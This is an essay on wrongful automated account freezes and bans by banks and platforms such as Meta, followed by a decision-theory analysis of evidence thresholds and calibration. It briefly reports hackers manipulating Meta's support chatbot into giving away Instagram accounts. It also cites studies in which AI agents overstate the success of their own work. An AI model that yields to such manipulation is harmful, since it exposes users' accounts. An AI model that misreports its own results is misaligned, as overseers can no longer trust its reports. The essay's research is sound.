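Payment firms sometimes keep a merchant's money without deciding that the merchant did anything wrong. Stripe's published policy allows it to hold the balance after it closes an account and to review the matter after 120 days. Stripe waits that long because cardholders commonly have about 120 days to dispute a purchase, and it may need the balance to cover refunds if the merchant has disappeared. But an honest seller who has already delivered the goods can go four months without money needed for stock and wages, and the review does not guarantee that Stripe will release it.

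In Asia, campaigns against money mules have led banks to freeze the accounts of people much further from the crime. Investigators trace stolen money from one account to the next, and banks freeze the accounts it passed through. A mule may spend some of that money at a noodle stall, which makes the stallholder's account look like another mule's. In September 2025 many Thai shopkeepers and online sellers complained that banks had frozen their accounts after payments like this. Some stopped accepting transfers and asked for cash. In response, the Thai authorities moved towards holding only the suspicious sum instead of freezing the whole account.

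India's Kerala High Court had already reached a similar answer in *Dr Sajeer v Reserve Bank of India* (2023). Banks had frozen people's accounts at the request of police investigating cybercrime, and the court told the banks to limit each freeze to the amount the police had named. This protects most of a trader's working money even if the trader can't yet prove where a payment came from. It helps less when the suspicious payment is nearly all the money in the account.

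### Why banks often give no reason

Banks in many countries must report suspected money laundering to the authorities in confidence. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has filed such a report. In Britain, an employee who reveals a report can go to prison for "tipping off" the customer. These rules are meant to stop criminals from moving their money or destroying evidence before the police can act.

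Secrecy makes an automated mistake much harder to correct. A landlord whose account resembles a money mule's could clear up the mistake with a few tenancy agreements, but only if the bank asked for them. The bank may fear that even a specific question would reveal its suspicion, so it says only that the account is "under review", and the landlord has to guess what to send.

The rules protect the report and any investigation, but they don't justify every silence. A bank can normally still tell a customer that it has frozen the account and how to complain. Bank of America was hardly hiding its suspicions when it failed to mention its freezes, because the same letters alleged that the cardholders' accounts or claims were involved in fraud.

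British law also sets a low threshold for suspicion. A bank need only think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the money is criminal. It can then ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend by months. A payment can therefore be delayed for weeks on evidence far too weak to prove an offence.

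In 2006 and 2007 HSBC delayed four transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman with investments in Zimbabwe, because its staff suspected money laundering. The bank told him little except that it was complying with its legal obligations. Shah sued for more than $300 million, saying that the Zimbabwean authorities had heard about the delays and seized his investments. The High Court dismissed his claim in *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012). It accepted that the bank's suspicion was genuine and held that HSBC had not been obliged to explain itself.

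## What happened when online platforms banned accounts automatically?

Bank of America's cardholders could at least sue under a law on electronic payments, but people who lose a social media account have no equivalent in most countries. The European Union requires platforms to give reasons and handle complaints. Elsewhere, users mostly depend on the company's own rules and appeal process.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts every year, according to Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions. Most of the disabled accounts are probably fakes that spammers create in bulk. But at that scale, even a very low error rate would lock out many real people.

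### Meta's two routes to a permanent ban

Most users who lose an account for what they post lose it by accumulating strikes. Meta removes a post that breaks its rules and may add a strike to the account. On Facebook, the first strike brings only a warning, and the next five limit certain features, such as posting in groups. A seventh strike stops the user from posting for a day, an eighth for three days, a ninth for a week and any further strike for 30 days, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Strikes expire after a year, and most violations don't add a strike if the post is more than 90 days old, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*.

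Meta disables the accounts of users who keep breaking its rules, but it's hard to tell after how many strikes. *Disabling accounts* allows for a 30-day restriction or a ban after five strikes, while *Restricting accounts* puts the 30-day restriction at ten. After advice from the Oversight Board, Meta raised the number of strikes needed for a penalty. The Board welcomed the change in a comment quoted in Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023).

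Meta also bans accounts for a single violation if it considers the violation "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material or making a credible threat to kill someone. The user gets no warning or milder penalty first.

A person can lose an account without posting anything. Meta may act on "signals" such as liking or saving material that breaks its more severe rules, or belonging to a group that Meta removed for breaking those rules. Meta's *Account Integrity* also allows it to disable an owner's other accounts, or accounts with a "close linkage" to a network of rule-breakers.

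The strike system limits the harm from mistakes. If the software wrongly removes a holiday photo, the user gets a warning, and the strike disappears within a year even if nobody corrects the mistake. When the platform bans an account without using strikes, the user loses the whole account through a single software error.

### False accusations of child exploitation

Two fathers lost their Google accounts in this way in 2021, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022. One of them, whom she called Mark, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, years of family pictures and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

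Google found the photos with a classifier designed to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet, which may be the only way to find a child who is being abused now. The classifier correctly detected that the picture showed a naked child, but it couldn't determine why the father had taken it. Google's human reviewers didn't correct the mistake, and the company said they had not noticed a rash or redness in the photos.

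The San Francisco police investigated Mark and concluded that he had committed no crime. The detective had trouble reaching him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. Police in Houston cleared the other father, who had also taken photos for a doctor, and he didn't get his account back either.

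By 2025, many more Meta users were reporting false accusations. After Meta admitted that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups, users told the BBC, in *'There is a problem'*, that they had lost personal accounts too. More than 500 people eventually contacted the BBC. One of them, Ryan, got his Instagram account back after two months and described the tone of Meta's message as "Sorry we called you a paedophile for two months". The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too, hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account. Meta had presumably reversed the first ban without fixing whatever caused it.

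Tara Hanover told Boston 25 News, in *50K users say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram accounts*, that Meta had permanently disabled both her accounts and her teenage daughter's over alleged child sexual exploitation. Ryan was afraid that the police would knock on his door. His fear was reasonable, because Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the last three months of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Nobody outside Meta knows how many of those reports were mistaken, but an error rate of 1% would mean more than 26,000 in three months.

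Meta acted on 4.6 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025 and 9.9 million in the fourth, according to WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation*. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection, more false positives or some mixture of these.

Some of the accused had been hacked. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times got involved.

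Meta introduced an AI support chatbot partly to help people who were locked out of their accounts. In May 2026, hackers tricked it into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson (2026) reported about 20,000 affected accounts in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, while Constantin reported 34,000 in a later article.

### More AI, and a promise about appeals

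In March 2026 Meta announced that it would gradually hand more enforcement to newer AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It said the systems also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its previous tools covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would deploy only systems that consistently outperformed its existing methods.

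By June, language models had already replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta also laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done these reviews.

In its March announcement, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, "such as appeals of account disablement or reports to law enforcement". Constantin reports that Meta said in March it would let AI handle appeals, but the announcement doesn't support that reading. Meta had, however, said in December 2025, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, that appeals would include "AI assistance for eligible cases".

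Users' experiences since then make a large human role seem unlikely. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. One night in March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would delete all their information and that "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin describes the refusal as automated, although the appeal could also have spent that week waiting for a human reviewer.

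The case of Jasmine Ault, from Toronto, is clearer evidence of automated decisions. In September 2026 Meta shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. She spent about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports. A person could hardly have looked through the profile in that time. The only explanation she got for the Facebook ban was that the account "doesn't follow our rules", and she could reach only chatbots.

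Both cases might fit the wording of the promise. Employees arguably play a "key role" even if they only design the appeal software or check a sample of its refusals. But a user who reads that people are involved in appeals will expect a person to look at theirs.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The number of signatures is better evidence of anger than of mistaken bans, since some of the signers probably did break the rules. The group behind the petition, People Over Platforms, also offers account recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation.

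### Meta's figures

Meta told the Times that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. Those bans are therefore not evidence against the new tools. But the older tools also used AI, according to 凤凰网科技, so the cases still show what can happen when software bans people. Meta also didn't explain in its reply who or what refused the appeals.

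The two percentages are weaker evidence about account bans than they seem. In a fuller statement to the Guardian in November, quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said they apply "when enforcing against violating content". They therefore describe decisions about posts, most of which lead to a strike at worst. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and the percentages could hide that because they are averages. If Meta also made 15% more decisions, 13% fewer mistakes per decision would leave the total number of mistakes about the same.

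Meta's other error figure is even harder to interpret. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and it calls this "enforcement precision". Precision should be calculated as a share of the posts Meta removed, but Meta uses a share of everything posted, which comes to hundreds of billions of items. At 0.1%, every hundred billion items would include 100 million wrongful removals. The true number may be far lower, but the figure doesn't rule out a high error rate among removals, and it doesn't cover banned accounts. The appeal statistics that platforms publish in Europe are more useful.

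### Bans at the wrong moment

On October 17, 2026, No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m., Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for around 90 minutes, and the administrators could not get into it for several more hours. People who looked for the account while it was suspended could not find it, and restoring it later did not help them that afternoon.

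Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which a busy day of protest would produce. The next day he said Meta's security systems had detected "a Claude tool" reading profiles and posts. If that was the cause, Meta had the same problem as the banks that can't tell a customer's AI agent from a thief's software.

In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts before the October election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It told the court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This suggests that Meta can provide fast human review, at least for a few important accounts under court scrutiny.

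Smaller accounts wait longer. *Gazeta de Vargem Grande*, a newspaper in a small town north of São Paulo, still had not reached a person at Meta weeks after its page went offline. Speaking of the paper's service to the town, its editor told LatAm Journalism Review, "Bots don't understand that. They don't understand life" (*Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*).

It is unclear whether such cases are becoming more common. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Part of the increase may reflect more people reporting their cases to the group. But Meta employees said that layoffs had halved some moderation teams and that mistakes had become harder to correct.

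### A ban that came too late

Meta can also do harm by leaving an account active. In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. She told the Board that he had also stalked her offline and that his followers had sent her many threats.

Meta did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she happened to know. After the employees first requested a review, Meta removed a different post, which called her a "whore", and added a strike. It found the two threats only after they asked again, and then it permanently disabled the account. In the meantime, she had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board called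 the risk to her "intolerable" and pointed out that a victim without her connections would have had no one to ask for help. Victims of abuse and wrongly banned users both need someone at Meta to look at their case.

The Board upheld the ban. The user was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it, so the Board based its decision on the threats themselves. It found that they weren't figurative and made no contribution to public debate that might justify leaving them up. The user had also ignored many earlier warnings. The Board believed no milder penalty would have kept the journalist safe.

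It thought the delay had also been unfair to the user, because Meta dealt with several of his violations at once during the final review. If Meta had acted on each one when he posted it, he would have had more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour. This user was threatening a journalist's life, but the same delay could also hurt a less dangerous user, who might be permanently banned with little warning after behaviour that had seemed to be tolerated.

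Instagram has particularly few penalties short of a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this user's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, many of them never do, and this user made his threats in ordinary posts. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board suggested a read-only period, during which a user could log in but not post. It also wanted Meta to be able to suspend accounts for a long but limited time when a violation is egregious but there are mitigating factors.

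Meta chose this case and sent it to the Board. The ban was plainly justified, and the account holder made no statement, so the case was an easy test of whether Meta bans people wrongly. The more than 750 public comments were closer to the usual complaints. Many people wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, or had banned them after someone hacked their account. Others said they had opened a new account just to pay for Meta's premium support, and still got no useful help.

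One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* said that Meta had suspended the same account several times, reinstated it each time after finding no violation, and then banned it for good. The Board didn't verify the comments, and people angry about a ban are the most likely to write in. But if this account is accurate, Meta had good evidence that its software tended to misjudge that user's account, and the final ban should have required careful human review.

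Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. It wants platforms to publish which violations lead to an immediate ban and how many strikes add up to a ban. It also wants them to tell banned users which rule they broke, whether software made the decision and whether a government asked for it. Users should still be able to see their record and appeal after losing access.

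The Board said that running "the same decision through the same automated process" and expecting a different result is not an effective appeal. It said users should be able to give written reasons, and platforms should prioritise human review for borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. The Board also asked Meta to publish figures on bans, broken down by rule, region and language, which would fill most of the gap in Meta's current statistics.

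The Board also makes a riskier proposal, that platforms share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The user in this case did keep posting on other companies' platforms. But sharing a warning can also spread a mistake, as with Mastercard's list of merchants, so companies would need a reliable way to withdraw warnings.

None of this gives banned users a new place to appeal. The Board still has no standing authority to take their cases, although it hopes to get it.

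### Discord, OpenAI and YouTube

A bug caused Discord to wrongly ban people over Minecraft screenshots and other images of grids. It turned a brief pause on uploads into a ban and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, this affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July 2026, and roughly 200 more over a single weekend.

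OpenAI mistakenly suspended users too, in June 2026. Such mistakes matter more as people come to rely on AI models for their daily work.

In November 2025, creators complained that YouTube was terminating channels for no good reason, and many blamed AI. The best-known case was Enderman, a technology channel with more than 350,000 subscribers. Its creator said YouTube had linked it to a Japanese channel that he had nothing to do with and that had been terminated over copyright strikes. YouTube restored Enderman's channel, but said it had looked into the wider complaints, found no fault in its systems and overturned only a handful of terminations.

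Both accounts could be true. Most of the creators who complained may have broken the rules, while a few lost their channels because YouTube guessed wrong about who owned them. A creator has almost no way to disprove such a guess without seeing the evidence behind it, and YouTube, like the banks, has reason to keep that evidence from people who run networks of spam channels.

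## How sure should the system be before it acts?

To estimate how many of the customers it flags are honest, a bank needs both the detector's error rate and the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are fraudulent. The base rate is usually low.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts, or 4,500, and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the innocent ones, or 4,975. More than half of the 9,475 flagged accounts therefore belong to innocent people, and the detector's precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent) is 47.5%.

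Overall accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare. The bank's detector judges 99.45% of accounts correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would score 99.5%.

If 5% of accounts were fraudulent, about 90% of the accounts a detector flagged might be fraudulent, but that share would fall to about 8% if only 0.05% of accounts were. A bank that tests its software on a risky group, such as newly opened accounts, may therefore get excellent results and then wrongly flag thousands of people when it runs the software on everyone.

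### When a second signal helps

Before any flag, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 199. The detector is 180 times as likely to flag a fraudulent account as an innocent one (90% divided by 0.5%), so a flag raises the odds to 180 to 199, a probability of 47.5%, as above. A second, independent flag of equal strength multiplies the odds by 180 again and raises the probability to about 99.4%. Both detectors flag 4,050 fraudulent accounts and about 25 innocent ones, but the second detector misses 450 fraudulent accounts that the first one caught.

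Independence is a demanding condition because the second detector must still flag only 0.5% of the innocent accounts that the first one wrongly flagged. If it merely repeats the first detector's signal, it flags the same 9,475 accounts and the probability stays at 47.5%. If it wrongly flags a fifth of those innocent accounts, the probability rises to only about 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If one films a passer-by who resembles the defendant, the other probably will too.

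Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used a second check that made its decisions to stop child benefit more accurate, but later dropped it. Parents generally lose the benefit if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC used airline data to find claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks, then searched its payroll records for signs that they still worked in Britain. The payroll check cleared 12% of the matches before HMRC stopped any payments, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Of the claimants whose payments HMRC stopped, 61% were ineligible. Without the check, the figure would have been about 54%.

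When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after it had stopped the payments. The government said in a written answer that this was to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). The National Audit Office found that HMRC had been unable to use experienced staff as planned and thought the check too complicated for temporary workers. This time only 38% of the claimants proved ineligible. About 13,700 families wrongly lost payments, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Some had booked flights that they never took. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border, so no airline recorded their return.

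The missing check explains only part of the fall in precision. HMRC had also searched five years of travel records instead of one, and it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible claimants pass as eligible. But after HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check that autumn, about 40% of the eligible claimants got their payments back automatically. If the check restored those payments, running it first would have spared more than 5,000 families a suspension.

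A company might instead check the decision with a second AI model, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more of the same errors, even when different companies had built them.

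In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

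An AI agent that reviews a detector's flag may also defer to the detector. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents rarely rejected a specialist model's answers, even when they could have done better themselves. The agent in Sharma's fraud test did overrule its classifier, but it was usually wrong to do so.

Gathering more evidence improves a decision more than getting another opinion on the same evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on money-laundering alerts and scored them from 0 to 1 on a combination of precision and the share of suspicious cases caught. A model given only the alert scored 0.41, worse than older kinds of software. A system that also retrieved relevant evidence and checked the model's reasoning scored 0.62.

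### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an account is fraudulent, L the loss that the bank prevents by acting against a guilty account, and H the harm it does by acting against an innocent one. On average, acting prevents a loss of p × L and does harm of (1 − p) × H. The bank should act only if the first amount is larger:

p × L > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the evidence threshold:

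p > H / (H + L)

Suppose closing a fraudulent account prevents a loss of $500, while closing an innocent one costs its owner $5,000. The bank should be more than 91% sure that an account is fraudulent before closing it. For a two-day hold that costs an innocent customer $50, the bank needs to be only 9% sure, assuming the hold prevents the same loss.

At 47.5%, the bank may therefore hold the flagged accounts but should not close them. Closing all 9,475 would prevent $2.25 million of fraud but do almost $25 million of harm to innocent people. Holding them would do about $250,000 of harm. Closure is also harder to justify when the bank can hold accounts instead, because closure then has to prevent losses that a hold would not.

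The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same rule for criminal trials, where a jury should be more than 90% sure if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A large enough loss can justify drastic action on weak evidence. If closing the account were the only way to stop a $50,000 theft, the bank would need to be only 9% sure.

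In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares this reasoning to a doctor's decision about whether to treat a patient. The doctor weighs the benefit of treatment if the patient has the disease against the side effects if the patient doesn't. We expect a doctor to be more certain before amputating a leg than before prescribing a cream.

### Why a score is not a probability

The formula requires a probability, p, but many detectors produce a score that only looks like one. A score can be used as p only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often fraud occurs.

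Fraud models are often badly calibrated because of how engineers train them. Fraud is so rare that a model could label every account honest and still nearly always be right, so engineers often rebalance the training data until fraudulent and honest examples are equally common. The model then scores accounts as if half of all accounts were fraudulent. In the example above, such a model would give the flagged accounts a 99.4% chance of fraud when the true figure is 47.5%. A bank that trusted the score would close all of them and believe it had met its 91% threshold.

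In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured this effect on five public datasets using calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction came true. In one dataset, common cases outnumbered rare ones by 70 to 1. Discarding common cases until the two were equal in number raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because only about 50 training examples were left. In a much larger dataset, the error still rose from 0.022 to 0.123. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples of the rare cases, raised the error far less.

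Engineers can repair much of this with little effort. They take cases with known outcomes that the model has not trained on, check how often each score was right and adjust the scores to match. This reduced the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But researchers seldom look for the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies, and none of them reported a calibration measure. To adjust its scores, a bank also has to know which of its past suspects were guilty, and it may not be able to tell from its own records.

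Language models that moderate content have similar problems. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, and one flagged 85% of the harmless items. Adjusting one number per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Hu also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, which missed 19.4% of harmful items and flagged 9.7% of harmless ones. If only 0.5% of a platform's posts were harmful, about 96% of the model's flags would be wrong at those rates. The real share would probably be lower, since the test included many items meant to confuse moderators. With harmful content that rare, Hu found that the best of the ranked models was one that missed 54% of it, because that model raised so few false alarms.

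A model may be well calibrated on average and still make many mistakes when it is most confident, which is when companies make their most drastic decisions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore counted the mistakes that moderation models made with more than 90% confidence. Some of the models that were best at telling safe content from unsafe made many such mistakes.

A company can also ask a language model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same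 as a human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.

Agents have been much worse at predicting whether their own work will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked each to review its own solutions. On average, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% chance of success and achieved 22%, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this happens because agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

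Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs made them less overconfident. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a faulty solution an 85% chance of being right, while one told to look for bugs noticed the flaw and gave it 25%. A bank could tell an agent to look for innocent explanations before it recommends a freeze. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to look for bugs just lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

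Training can also make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched its eventual success in simulated household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A fraud agent with the same weakness might assign low confidence to money-mule cases in general but fail to identify which customers it had wrongly accused.

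### What courts require

Courts have long had to decide how much evidence is enough. They usually avoid numbers, but some scholars have proposed rough equivalents for the legal standards. The last column uses the threshold formula in reverse to show how harmful a mistaken action must be, compared with a mistaken failure to act, for each standard to make sense.

| Standard of proof | Rough probability | Implied ratio of H to L |
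|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | No agreed number | None |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | Above 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75–80% | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90–95% | 9 to 19 |

In the example, closing an account after a single flag would not meet even the balance of probabilities. The 91% threshold for closure is close to the criminal standard. Suspicion is a better standard for a brief hold than for a long freeze. In Britain, a "more than fanciful" possibility of money laundering can delay a payment for weeks. The formula would support this only if the delay did little harm or the crime was very serious.

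In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the ordinary standard in American civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". But governments must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital, take away their citizenship or "sever completely and irrevocably" a parent's rights. By analogy, a system should need stronger evidence to close an account permanently than to place a hold.

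The analogy is limited because these are rules for courts and the Court reserved the higher standard for unusual cases. In *Carrera*, workers claiming overtime pay argued that the higher standard should apply because they might be poor and their employer controlled much of the evidence. Many customers with frozen accounts could make the same argument, but the Court unanimously rejected it.

Philosophers of law also disagree about whether a high probability is enough. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise the expected costs of injustice, which leads to a threshold like the one above. Opponents reply that a person can be very likely to be guilty without any evidence about what they did. If 95% of the accounts in a network are fraudulent, an owner picked at random is 95% likely to be a fraudster, even if nobody has looked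 at that owner's behaviour. A platform that bans a creator because of a supposed link to another channel relies on much the same reasoning.

### Conditions that no score can outweigh

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that certain conditions must all be met before a system acts, however high the score. In the main example, a platform's software is about to disable an account. The account has repeated automated flags, resembles known malicious accounts, has a history of suspicious activity and gets a high confidence score from the model. Together these signals exceed the threshold, but the platform has not checked the context, and a hijacked device or a campaign of false reports could explain all of them. Under Lavi's rule, the missing check blocks the suspension, and the software must wait, ask for more information or pass the case to someone else.

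Lavi also offers a proof that a weighted score is not equivalent to a rule that requires every condition to be met. A case can fail one required condition but have strong enough signals elsewhere for its total to reach the threshold. The scoring system would then act even though the rule would not allow it.

The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves, and a company can prevent that. Suppose four signals each range from 0 to 1 and the software acts only if they total at least 3.5. If one of them is below 0.5, the total can't reach 3.5, however high the other three are. Lavi might fairly reply that this score is really a set of hard conditions, but that means a company can set up a score to enforce them.

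In the suspension example, better calibration would also solve part of the problem. The four signals may all come from the same false reports, in which case a score that treats them as independent will be much too high. The case for a firm rule is that companies often fail to notice such errors, and a required check still protects the customer when p is wrong.

The rule is most convincing for conditions unrelated to guilt, such as whether the company told the person what it was doing and gave them a way to appeal. Evidence of fraud, however strong, doesn't show that the company did either. If those protections matter, a higher score shouldn't allow the software to act without them.

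Lavi mentions possible categories of conditions, such as "sufficient context" and "proportionality", but doesn't specify the conditions or who should choose them. Deciding how much context is sufficient requires another threshold, so the hard question of where to set one remains. If the company chooses the conditions, it can also make them easy to meet or remove them when they become inconvenient. HMRC's payroll check was effectively a required condition until operational staff moved it without a formal risk assessment. A condition would protect people better if staff needed approval from someone outside the fraud team to change it.

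Lavi's model also treats every condition as either true or false, with no chance of error in checking it. Suppose the bank requires confirmation from the imperfect second detector described earlier, which wrongly confirms a fifth of the innocent accounts. An account that meets this condition still has only about an 80% chance of being fraudulent, which is too low to justify closing it, so the bank needs the probability threshold as well as the condition.

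Checks can also stop the system from acting when it should. If an action must meet five conditions, and each check correctly passes 95% of the cases that meet its condition, the bank will fail to take about 23% of justified actions, assuming the errors are independent. This is tolerable if the account stays on hold while someone investigates, but not if a thief can keep emptying it.

### Pricing the harm

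A company that acts at any threshold implicitly puts a price on H, even though a false accusation of child exploitation and the loss of fifteen years of family photographs have no market value. If it closes accounts at 50%, it treats closing an innocent person's account as no worse than failing to prevent a $500 loss.

A rough range for the harm is often enough. If wrongful closure does between $2,000 and $20,000 of harm, the threshold for preventing a $500 loss lies between 80% and 98%. The bank doesn't need a more precise estimate to see that 47.5% is too low. When L is also hard to estimate in dollars, as when a child may be in danger, the formula can't give a usable threshold, but it still shows which two harms the company has to compare.

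H also varies from person to person. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* quotes a warning that, for a poor family, even a short break in child benefit can mean missed rent, debt or a trip to the food bank. Collecting enough information to identify people in that position would be intrusive. A bank could instead set its threshold for the customers a mistake would hurt most, at least for accounts that receive wages or benefits.

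The other objection is that companies don't bear most of H. Suppose wrongly closing an account costs the customer $5,000 but costs the bank only $50 in lost profit. If the bank bears the full $500 fraud loss, it minimizes its own losses by closing accounts when the probability of fraud reaches 9%, although the fair threshold is 91%. The formula gives the threshold a company should use if it cares about its customers' losses as much as its own, which may not be the one it uses.

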